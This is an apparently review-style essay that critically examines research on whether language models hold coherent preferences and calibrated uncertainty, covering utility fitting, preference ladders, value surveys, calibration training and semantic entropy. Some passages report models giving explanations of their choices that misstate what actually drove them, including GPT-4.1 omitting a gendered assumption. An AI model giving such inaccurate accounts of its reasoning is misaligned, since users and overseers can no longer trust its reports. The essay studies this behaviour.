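The best-known argument that language models have real preferences uses this formula. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

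With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm chose which ones to test. It concentrated on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model to each language model's choices and checked whether it predicted choices they had held back.

More capable models, as measured by MMLU scores, chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. These models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles occurred in less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chose by tossing a coin. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow.

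Other results suggest that the utilities describe more than answers to one kind of prompt. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed very similar across seven languages, different labels for the options, and prompts that contained long software engineering logs.

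But these are averages over hundreds of outcomes, most of which differ so much that almost any sensible ranking would order them the same way, as with a kayak and an asteroid impact. In the example with A, B and C, where the model has a weak but coherent preference, single answers would form a cycle 22% of the time, almost as often as coin tosses would. A cycle rate below 1% therefore implies that few of the sampled triples were near-ties. That low rate is good evidence that large models rank very different outcomes consistently, but weak evidence about a question on which the model splits 60/40.

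The accuracy measure has a similar limit. The researchers reduced each set of answers to whichever option won more often, so a 60/40 split counted the same as 99/1. A fitted model can therefore score well by predicting which option won more often, without predicting how often the other one won.

In one experiment on contested questions, Mazeika and colleagues measured models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and compared them with those of politicians, as simulated by Llama 3.3 70B. The models' preferences were close together, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. If each model's answers depended only on incidental details of each prompt, different models would be unlikely to lean the same way. The result suggests that many models have a real lean across policies as a group, though it doesn't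 establish one on any particular policy.

### What counts as noise

In the Thurstonian model, the standard deviations absorb whatever the average utilities can't explain. Mazeika and colleagues call this remaining inconsistency noise, but that label doesn't identify its cause. If a model preferred one outcome in formal prompts and the other in casual ones, pooling the answers would produce the same split as chance, even though the style of the prompt predicted every answer. Trhlik and colleagues found that the type of writing task shifts models' choices, which suggests that some of the inconsistency is predictable.

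Mazeika and colleagues found that when two outcomes were close, GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever outcome had that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". They interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and utilities fitted to the averaged choices were much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

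The better predictions justify the averaging, but they don't establish that the model is indifferent. A strong pull towards "A" can hide a weak preference. Suppose the model favours an outcome by 0.25, which would normally give a 60/40 split, and the label "A" adds 2 to whichever outcome has it. The model then chooses the outcome 99% of the time when it is option A and 4% of the time when it is option B. The average is about 51%, so the preference looks like indifference. For the same reason, balancing the order of "yes" and "no" in the euthanasia question removes the direction of the bias but doesn't restore the original 60/40 split.

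### Ladders of better outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. A model that prefers A to B should normally still prefer A when A gets better. They therefore took outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three progressively worse and three progressively better versions of each. Their instructions give the example of changing a poor-quality generator into an excellent one.

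GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed. The researchers compared every step of those 100 ladders with the same 30 unrelated statements. They ran each comparison 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder outcome over one statement as the outcome improved.

A curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if the rate never falls from one step to the next:

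p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed. The table gives the results for the six models tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns show how many curves had a statistically significant upward trend on the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which tolerates small dips.

| Model | Strictly monotone, no reasoning | Strictly monotone, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
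|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, and that reasoning matters more than size. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the pass rate at every size, and the medium-sized model did better than the largest. But reasoning helped Claude and Nemotron much less, and GLM did worse with it.

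When two steps of the same ladder appeared side by side, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average (99.0% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning), so misunderstanding the ladders doesn't explain their failures. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures are contradictions in the models' preferences, since the same model ranks the steps correctly but reverses them when comparing each with something else.

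### Why a near-tie can break the strict test

A model can fail this test without having incoherent values. Suppose the seven steps differ only slightly in utility and are all nearly tied with the comparison statement, so small effects of each step's wording decide which option wins. If the ladder outcome wins at each step with a probability of 0.6, independently of the other steps, the curve will pass only when all the losses come before all the wins, which happens about 8% of the time.

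Random sampling would make the test even harder to pass. If a model had a true probability of 60% of choosing the ladder outcome at every step, 20 independent trials per step would produce a passing curve only about once in 540 attempts. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness, but not the effects of wording.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that the models' choices were too decisive to be noise, with rates close to 0 or 1. But at temperature 0, even the model in the euthanasia example would look decisive, so a near-tie could also produce such rates.

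A flat curve always passes. If a model rejects the ladder outcome at all seven steps, the rate never falls, so the curve counts as monotone even though improving the outcome made no difference. This may partly explain Claude Opus 4.6's high score. It passed most often when reasoning, but it had the fewest curves with an upward trend, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. Reasoning also reduced the share of upward trends in all six models. Some of the apparent gain in coherence from reasoning may therefore come from more one-sided choices, which leave fewer near-ties to reverse.

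Few of the ladders were also clearly shown to change only the intended property at each step. When GPT-5.5 checked for this, 9 of the 146 ladders passed clearly, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ladders, which make up at least 91 of the final 100. They also acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

The less strict measures show that models' choices do follow the ladders. Across all 16 configurations, 77.2% of the curves had a significant upward trend. This figure is probably somewhat high, because the test treats repeated trials at temperature 0 as independent evidence when they are mostly copies of one another. Isotonic R², which measures how well each curve matches the closest curve that only rises or only falls, averaged 0.93 out of 1. A falling curve can score as well as a rising one, so this average doesn't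 show that better outcomes won more often.

The prediction test avoids the problem with repeated trials, because it keeps all 20 trials of a comparison together. Like isotonic R², though, it would also reward a model that consistently chose the ladder outcome less often as it improved. For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues fitted the formula

log-odds of choosing the ladder outcome = α + β(t − 4) + γ_c

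to 80% of the comparisons, where t is the step and γ_c allows for how attractive the comparison statement c is. They then predicted the rest. If we pick one trial in which the model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the step numbers, the figure was 66.4%. Knowing the step improved the predictions significantly for about 95% of the ladders.

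These results fit weak preferences and small disturbances fairly well. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that models have no preferences beyond a single prompt, because then a choice at one step would give no information about the choice at another.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that monotonicity varied by subject. Without reasoning, it averaged 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. They argue that ordinary noise would affect all subjects equally, so the differences probably reflect disagreements in the training data. But noise has the most effect where utilities are close together, which can happen more often in some subjects than in others. They also had only three ladders about personal freedom and one about religion, too few to say much about either.

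### Predictable choices, unreliable explanations

Preferences can also show up as weights on the features of the options. In a study of this kind, Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and neither option was better on all of them. The researchers tested four model families with and without reasoning, and fitted the formula

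log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

where d_f is A's advantage on attribute f, measured in levels, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety 0.6. If drug A is one level more effective and drug B is one level safer, the log-odds are 0.4 and the model chooses A 60% of the time. If A becomes two levels more effective, the log-odds rise to 1.4 and the rate to 80%. A weak preference of this kind carries over to new cases in a predictable way.

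The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. Giving every attribute equal weight was less accurate, so the models seem to have prioritized some attributes over others. Irrelevant attributes had almost no influence. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models named symmetry as the most important attribute in only 0.3% of their answers.

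Even so, models didn't always make the same choice. Freedman and Toni presented each problem in four versions, with the options and attributes in different orders, and sampled each version three times. Any two of the 12 answers matched 73.3% of the time on average. A model that chose one option in 60% of cases would give matching answers 52% of the time, so these choices were typically more stable than those in the euthanasia example. Full agreement across all 12 answers was still uncommon. The researchers call the underlying structure "probabilistic and local" and claim only a weak form of belief.

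It is less clear that these weights are values. The prompts gave the model a goal, such as the best outcome for patients after five years. A model that gives efficacy more weight might just expect effective drugs to serve that goal better. Someone asking about euthanasia, however, usually wants to know which goals should count.

Models' explanations of their choices were less reliable than the choices themselves. The attribute a model named as most important matched the one with the largest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes had similar influence. The mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where those two were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where one attribute clearly dominated.

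Freedman and Toni then removed one attribute at a time from the prompt in 314 mismatches. Removing the attribute the formula identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36.0%. A model that cites personal autonomy as its reason for approving of euthanasia might therefore be responding mainly to another part of the prompt, such as the patient's suffering.

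### General principles and particular cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices. The two often differ in people. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested whether they also differ in models. They wrote 23 general questions about principles such as fairness and risk, along with concrete cases in which the model had to choose between two options. They estimated the stated preference from ten paraphrases of each general question and the revealed preference from the concrete cases, then calculated

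deviation = |P(principle, given the case) − P(principle)|

The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. It did take sides in concrete cases, so a model that declines to state a general position on euthanasia may still lean one way when someone describes a patient.

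Some deviations from a stated principle don't contradict it. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is morally acceptable. It also chose to have a self-driving car swerve and hit one person instead of five, but not if swerving would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, but someone can accept one death to prevent five and reject two, because the general question covered only one death.

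In another example, the general question was whether people value attractiveness over money when choosing a partner. GPT-4.1 said yes, and when it played a man called Peter, it chose the more attractive of two women. When it played a woman called Kate with the same looks and income, it chose the richer man. It justified this choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only difference between Kate and Peter. The example shows that the model made a gendered assumption and left it out of its explanation. But it doesn't show a conflict between two of the model's preferences, because the general answer was a belief about what people want, not a preference of its own.

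The small number of answers also inflates the deviation. If a model had the same 60% probability in both settings and gave ten answers in each, the two estimated rates would still differ by about 0.17 on average. Gu and colleagues wrote all their prompts by hand and acknowledge that the set is small. Their study is good evidence that a general question can be a poor guide to particular choices, but 0.37 is too uncertain to use as the typical gap.

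### A stable core in 106 models

The broadest evidence for stable values comes from surveys. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios. They converted the answers into scores on ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence and power, and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 World Values Survey participants.

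Individual answers often changed. In a separate test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose emojis for Twitter posts at a temperature of 0.2, and over half of the queries produced different answers across five runs. The value scores were much more stable. Zhang and colleagues describe the models' answers as varying around a fixed core. For 11 of the 21 models they report in detail, the scores varied less than those of any national group of people.

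A stable average doesn't require stable answers, though. Suppose a survey contains 100 yes/no questions and a model answers each one yes with a probability of 0.6. The share of yes answers will usually be within ten percentage points of 60%, but on average 48% of the individual answers will differ between two runs. The survey would show a steady lean even though the model had no firm answer to any question.

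The comparison with people also exaggerates the models' stability. The spread of a national group's scores includes disagreement between people, whereas the spread of a model's scores comes from one model. To find out whether a model is steadier than a person, researchers would need to ask the same person many times.

The core was also firmer in some models than in others. The spread was 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest of the 21 models. Zhang and colleagues report that values became more concentrated from GPT-2 to GPT-5, but in their figures GPT-5 has a wider spread than GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.150 against 0.099).

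The researchers added descriptions of economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy to the prompts. The models' scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while their scores for benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) barely changed. When models reasoned before answering, their scores became 10–14% less sensitive to most of these factors but 13% more sensitive to risk. Some of a model's value scores can therefore be stable while others depend heavily on the situation.

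### How the findings fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from measuring different things. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether one scale can summarise choices among hundreds of outcomes, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether average scores stay within a narrow range. Ajayi and colleagues required seven related choices to fall in exactly the right order. A model with clear preferences between very different outcomes but many near-ties between similar ones could do well on the first two tests and badly on the third.

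Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability across 23 models. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern, and in their study Llama 3.1 8B slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This newer study is a good reason to doubt that larger models are always more coherent, but it doesn't refute the earlier trend, because it used a different measure and its clearest comparison involved only three sizes of one model. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

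Mazeika and colleagues interpret the leftover inconsistency as noise around a real preference, while Ajayi and colleagues see it as a sign that the preference isn't coherent. Neither study settles this, because the answer depends on whether the reversals occur only in near-ties and whether irrelevant cues predict them.

The evidence suggests that a current model's answers to the euthanasia question probably depend in a fairly regular way on considerations such as pain and consent, and not just on the individual prompt. But a 60/40 split is close to a tie, where the wording of the prompt can affect the answer about as much as a slight preference does. A model can have stable values and still have no preference on this question.

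## When a split answer expresses calibrated uncertainty

A near-even split can reflect uncertainty about the answer rather than a weak or missing preference. Someone who finds the arguments for euthanasia slightly stronger than those against it might put the chance that it is acceptable at 60%. If a model's probabilities worked this way, we could learn something about the strength of the case from a 60/40 split in its answers. To test whether they do, we have to know what the 60% should match.

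### What a probability can match

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with how often its answers prove right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

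ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 50 at 90% confidence, of which 35 are right. The answers at 60% add nothing to the error. Those at 90% add 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90|, so the ECE is 0.10.

A model can have a low ECE without knowing much. If 60% of the statements in a test are true, a model that gives each one a 60% probability of being true has an ECE of 0, although it can't tell true statements from false ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When Hobelsberger and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, how confident it was about school mathematics problems,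 it did badly on both measures. Its average stated confidence was 98.8%, but it was right 65.1% of the time, and its AUROC was 0.55.

On a contested factual question, such as the effects of minimum wages, the probability a model assigns to an answer can be accurate, even if economists take years to settle the question.

A model's split answers can also match the share of people who hold each view. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), for example, gave 14 models 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means sacrificing someone else, and measured how far their answers diverged from the human consensus. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models allocating scarce organs can seem to agree with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. A model that matches people's answers is a good guide to opinion, but the match doesn't show which opinion is right.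 If two countries have opposite majorities on euthanasia, a model could match either one equally well.

Finally, the 60% could be a credence, or degree of belief, that euthanasia is acceptable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that some uncertainty about which values or norms to follow is desirable in a model because human values evolve and social norms conflict. That is a reason for a model not to be certain, but it doesn't settle whether the credence should be 60% or 90%.

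Good calibration on factual questions also doesn't show that a model's credence on a contested question is calibrated. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated on 10,000 factual questions, but one gives "euthanasia is acceptable" a credence of 60% and the other gives it 95%. Their calibration records are identical, and no later event will count as evidence against either credence.

Moral questions don't provide the feedback that factual questions do, though calibration may be a general skill, so that a model which weighs evidence well also weighs moral arguments well. If developers used people's verdicts as feedback instead, they would train the model to match the share of people who hold each view. They can still run some checks. For example, a model's credences in "acceptable" and "not acceptable" should add up to 100%, but a credence of 60% or 95% in "acceptable" could pass that check.

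### Holding a credence and sampling an answer

Even when a question has a true answer, a calibrated 60% credence in yes is a poor reason to answer yes only 60% of the time. Across many such questions, always answering yes is right 60% of the time, while sampling answers at 60/40 is right only 52% of the time. The loss is greatest at a credence of 75%, where sampling lowers accuracy from 75% to 62.5%.

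A calibrated model could instead state the probability, as in "Probably yes, but I'm only about 60% sure." If it gave that answer in all 100 samples, it would be consistent and still express its uncertainty. By contrast, a model whose answers split 60/40 could write "definitely" in every sample.

Pretraining favours giving "yes" a probability of 0.6 when that is the best prediction of the next word. Sampling then produces about 60 confident yeses and 40 confident noes in every 100 answers, but a user who asks once sees only one of them. Sampling makes more sense when the aim is to represent a population that is split 60 to 40, since a model that always answered yes would leave out the 40% who disagree.

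### Training models to state a probability

To get a model to state its confidence honestly, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded it according to both its answer and its stated probability p of being right. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer has a true probability q of being right, the expected reward is

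q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The slope of the expected score is 2q − 2p, which is zero at p = q, so the average score is highest when the stated probability p matches the believed probability q. If q is 0.6, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.20.

On factual questions, training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that Guo and colleagues class as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

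The model didn't achieve this just by stating a low number every time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that always stated 35.8% would score 0.23. The trained model scored 0.166, so its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Under these rewards, the marker raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is below about 57%. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score higher on average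 by leaving the marker out, so the absence of a marker doesn't mean the model is sure.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model for correct answers and for samples that agree more when they are correct, so that wrong answers recur less often across samples. It doesn't ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Like Guo and colleagues' rewards, this method requires an answer key. Anyone who used it to train a model on euthanasia would first have to decide which answer is correct.

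Without such training, a stated number may not be a credence about the question. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a small Meta model answered trolley problems and rated its confidence. It gave an 8 or 9 when it chose to divert the trolley. It also gave an 8 when it chose no action and wrote that there is no one "right" answer, or that the decision depends on individual moral perspectives. In those cases, the rating can't express confidence in an action. It might express confidence that the question is open, or only reflect a habit of giving high ratings.

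### Asking instead of answering

A model can also respond to a conflict between values by asking what the user wants. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested six leading models on 100 writing requests that conflicted mildly with the values developers usually train into them, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question instead of complying in 60 cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 42. None of the other four did so in more than five. When a second version of the prompts pushed explicitly for the unkind framing, Opus refused and offered an alternative in 91 cases. This suggests many of its earlier questions were about whether the user wanted something unkind.

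These were ordinary requests with an awkward premise, so they aren't a direct test of contested moral questions. A clarifying question helps if the user has information that the model lacks, such as whether "euthanasia" includes patients who cannot consent, or whether the question is about law or ethics. If the model's answers still split 60/40 after the user answers, further clarification won't resolve the split.

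Models also have trouble recognising why they are uncertain. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions, some of which were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. The models could answer, report a problem with the question, or report that the question exceeded their abilities. The paper scored each kind of report with F1, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. On questions that required knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% for recognising flawed questions but only 29.0% for recognising its own limits.

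Reasoning at length didn't reliably help. On mathematical problems, the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8% for recognising its own limits, while the version trained to reason at length scored 0.0%, though it solved slightly more of the problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may teach a model to assume that a solution exists and to attribute its failures to the question. The difficulty of a contested moral question needn't come from a flaw in the question or from the model's limits, since the question can be clear and a more capable model may still not produce an answer that everyone accepts.

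### Semantic entropy, step by step

When a model doesn't state its uncertainty, researchers can estimate it from repeated answers. Entropy measures how spread out those answers are. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.971 bits, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

For longer answers, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, the measure that Marjanović and colleagues later applied to disputed facts. It has three steps:

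1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Once the two versions of "Paris" are in one group, the split is 90/10 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. (Kuhn and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.94 and 0.33.)

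The grouping matched human labels about 93–96% of the time on two sets of factual questions. Opinions are probably harder to group. "Yes, if the patient consents" and "No, unless the patient consents" begin with opposite words but express nearly the same position.

The third step also had a problem. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that Kuhn and colleagues averaged −log p over the groups as if they had sampled the groups in proportion to their probabilities, which they had not. If each group counts once, a 90/10 split gives (0.152 + 3.322)/2 = 1.74 bits, more than the 1-bit maximum for two groups. Weighting each group by its probability gives the correct value of 0.47 bits.

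*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses semantic entropy to find "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model named the right variant in some samples and a different one in others. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored shared meanings.

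The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as a common misconception it learned from its training data. It can also raise false alarms. In one case, it treated a full date and the year alone as different answers, although both were correct.

### Consistency and correctness

The link between consistency and correctness also appears in agents, which are models that use tools to complete a task in several steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, running each question ten times per model at a temperature of 0.7. A model counted as consistent on a task if its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they used four or more.

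| Model | Correct on consistent tasks | Correct on inconsistent tasks | Correlation of variety with correctness, allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | −0.16 |

Accuracy was 82–87% on consistent tasks and 41–65% on inconsistent ones. Much of the gap comes from difficulty, since hard questions cause both errors and varied behaviour. After Mehta allowed for difficulty, the relationship between consistency and accuracy remained significant for three models but disappeared for Claude, which was right so often that its accuracy varied little. The consistency measure also counts actions rather than answers, so two runs that reach the same answer by different routes can make a task look inconsistent.

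Repeating a question was more useful for deciding when to trust a model than for improving its answers. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the models answered only if all three runs agreed, three of them were right on 87–88% of the questions they answered but left 38–46% unanswered. Gemini gained very little. Agreement was a better sign of correctness than the models' own statements of confidence, which had an AUROC of only 0.48–0.55.

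Repeating a question doesn't reveal errors that a model makes consistently. Depending on the model, 5.5–10% of tasks were answered wrong consistently. These tasks accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, so asking again was a less effective way to find mistakes in Claude, the more consistent model.

None of this carries over to questions without an agreed answer. Mehta could calculate how often consistent answers were right only because each question had an answer key.

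A factual question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that has learned the answer can repeat it, while one that is guessing tends to give different answers. This link between consistency and knowledge may not apply to euthanasia, which has well-developed arguments on both sides, because a model could repeat either position reliably. Repeated samples also aren't independent evidence, since they all come from the same weights. If preference training turned a 60% majority of raters into a 99% probability of yes, the entropy would fall from 0.97 to 0.08 bits without any new evidence about the ethics of euthanasia.

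### Dividing the entropy

A total of 0.971 bits doesn't show where the variation comes from. If some variable S affects the answer Y, we can divide the entropy H into two parts:

H(Y) = Σₛ p(s) H(Y | s) + I(Y; S)

The sum is the average entropy that remains once we know S. The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much our uncertainty about the answer falls when we learn S.

In the earlier example, speaker A has 60% of the weight and says yes 90% of the time, while speaker B has 40% and says yes 15% of the time. A's answers have an entropy of 0.469 bits and B's have 0.610, so the average within speakers is 0.6 × 0.469 + 0.4 × 0.610 = 0.525 bits. The total is 0.971 bits, and the other 0.446 come from uncertainty about who is speaking. The same total can be divided very differently between these two parts, as two extreme cases show.

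| Source of the 60/40 split | Total | Within speakers | Between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers A and B | 0.971 | 0.525 | 0.446 |
| Every speaker says yes 60% of the time | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| 60% of speakers always say yes, 40% always say no | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |

The meaning of the mutual information depends on what S stands for. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and giving the model more knowledge wouldn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

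If S is the reading of the prompt, the mutual information measures ambiguity. If a model answers firmly under each reading of "euthanasia", all of its uncertainty about the answer comes from uncertainty about which reading the user meant. Asking the user would resolve this, but further training on medical ethics wouldn't. Methods that compare answers to several clarifications of a prompt therefore treat the mutual information as aleatoric.

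If S is instead a trained model, the mutual information measures ignorance. Researchers can train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and ask each the same question. If one gives "yes" a probability of 90% and another gives it 15%, the data evidently didn't determine the answer, and the difference came from chance in training. More data should bring the networks closer together, so the mutual information is epistemic uncertainty. The average entropy within each network is aleatoric uncertainty.

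Training many large models is very expensive, so most studies sample only one. This may explain why researchers label the same kind of variation differently. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation* treats semantic entropy as aleatoric because it takes the model's weights as given. Hobelsberger and colleagues say that consistency between samples captures a form of epistemic uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues describe the entropy of a model's output as its total uncertainty, and say that measuring the epistemic part requires mutual information. This last account fits the formula best, and it implies that repeated answers from one model can't separate ignorance from variation in the data.

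Even with clarified prompts, a model that knows little about a topic may give the same answer under every reading, which makes an ambiguous question look clear. *From Answers to Interpretations* therefore ignores the answers and measures how varied the readings are. This method identified ambiguous questions with an average AUROC of 0.63, against 0.61 for the best methods that used answers. It takes less compute, but neither approach is very accurate.

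On a contested question, low mutual information can show that networks agree about what texts say without showing that the question is settled. Suppose ten networks learn from a corpus in which 60% of the texts approve of euthanasia and no cue separates them from the rest. All ten would learn to give yes a probability of about 0.6, as the loss derivation predicts. Because all ten agree, the mutual information between network and answer would be close to 0, which suggests almost no epistemic uncertainty. The networks would have little left to learn about what such texts say, but whether euthanasia is acceptable would be as uncertain as before.

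### Moral dilemmas in 2023

In an early survey of models' moral choices, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 scenarios with a clearly preferable action, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither action was clearly better. In one of the ambiguous scenarios, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to assist in her suicide.

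Each scenario appeared in six forms, which combined three question styles with two orders of the options. The models answered each form of an ambiguous scenario ten times at temperature 1. Scherrer and colleagues measured the average entropy within forms and the divergence between forms, which add up to the total entropy. For example, a model that always chose the first option would have no entropy within any form but a total entropy of 1 bit.

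Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and split in the ambiguous ones. A well-calibrated respondent might do the same, but a model that had only learned how often people take each side might too. Some splits came from the question format. Most models were fairly decisive within a single form of the question, and some of these gave inconsistent answers across forms. When a model gave no valid answer to a form, the researchers recorded a 50% probability, which would make a failure to follow instructions look like indecision.

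Seven models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two Claude models, showed clear preferences even in ambiguous scenarios. Their average total entropy was about 0.7 bits, equivalent to a split of roughly 80/20. GPT-4, both Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 made especially similar choices, and all four strongly preferred to refuse the mother's request.

Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced these leanings. Most of the open models, which were trained only on academic tasks, were less decisive. But one of the seven decisive models, Google's Flan-T5 XL, was also trained only on academic tasks, and the groups also differed in size and developer. The survey therefore couldn't isolate the effect of preference training.

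### Calibration after post-training

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later compared base models with the assistants made from them, using questions that have correct answers. It tested four model families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When base models answered directly, the probabilities they gave to the meanings of their answers were well calibrated, even in models with at most a billion parameters. According to the paper, standard pretraining produces this calibration as long as the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts to write.

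Post-training can break this calibration. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers pushes a model toward overconfidence, because always giving the likelier answer scores better on average than giving each answer in proportion to its probability. If training succeeds completely, a model with a calibrated 60/40 split will give the likelier answer every time, even though that answer still has only a 60% chance of being right.

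Base models that were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first, possibly because chains of reasoning go wrong in different ways. If 60% of the chains reach one answer and the rest are spread over many others, that answer may be right far more than 60% of the time.
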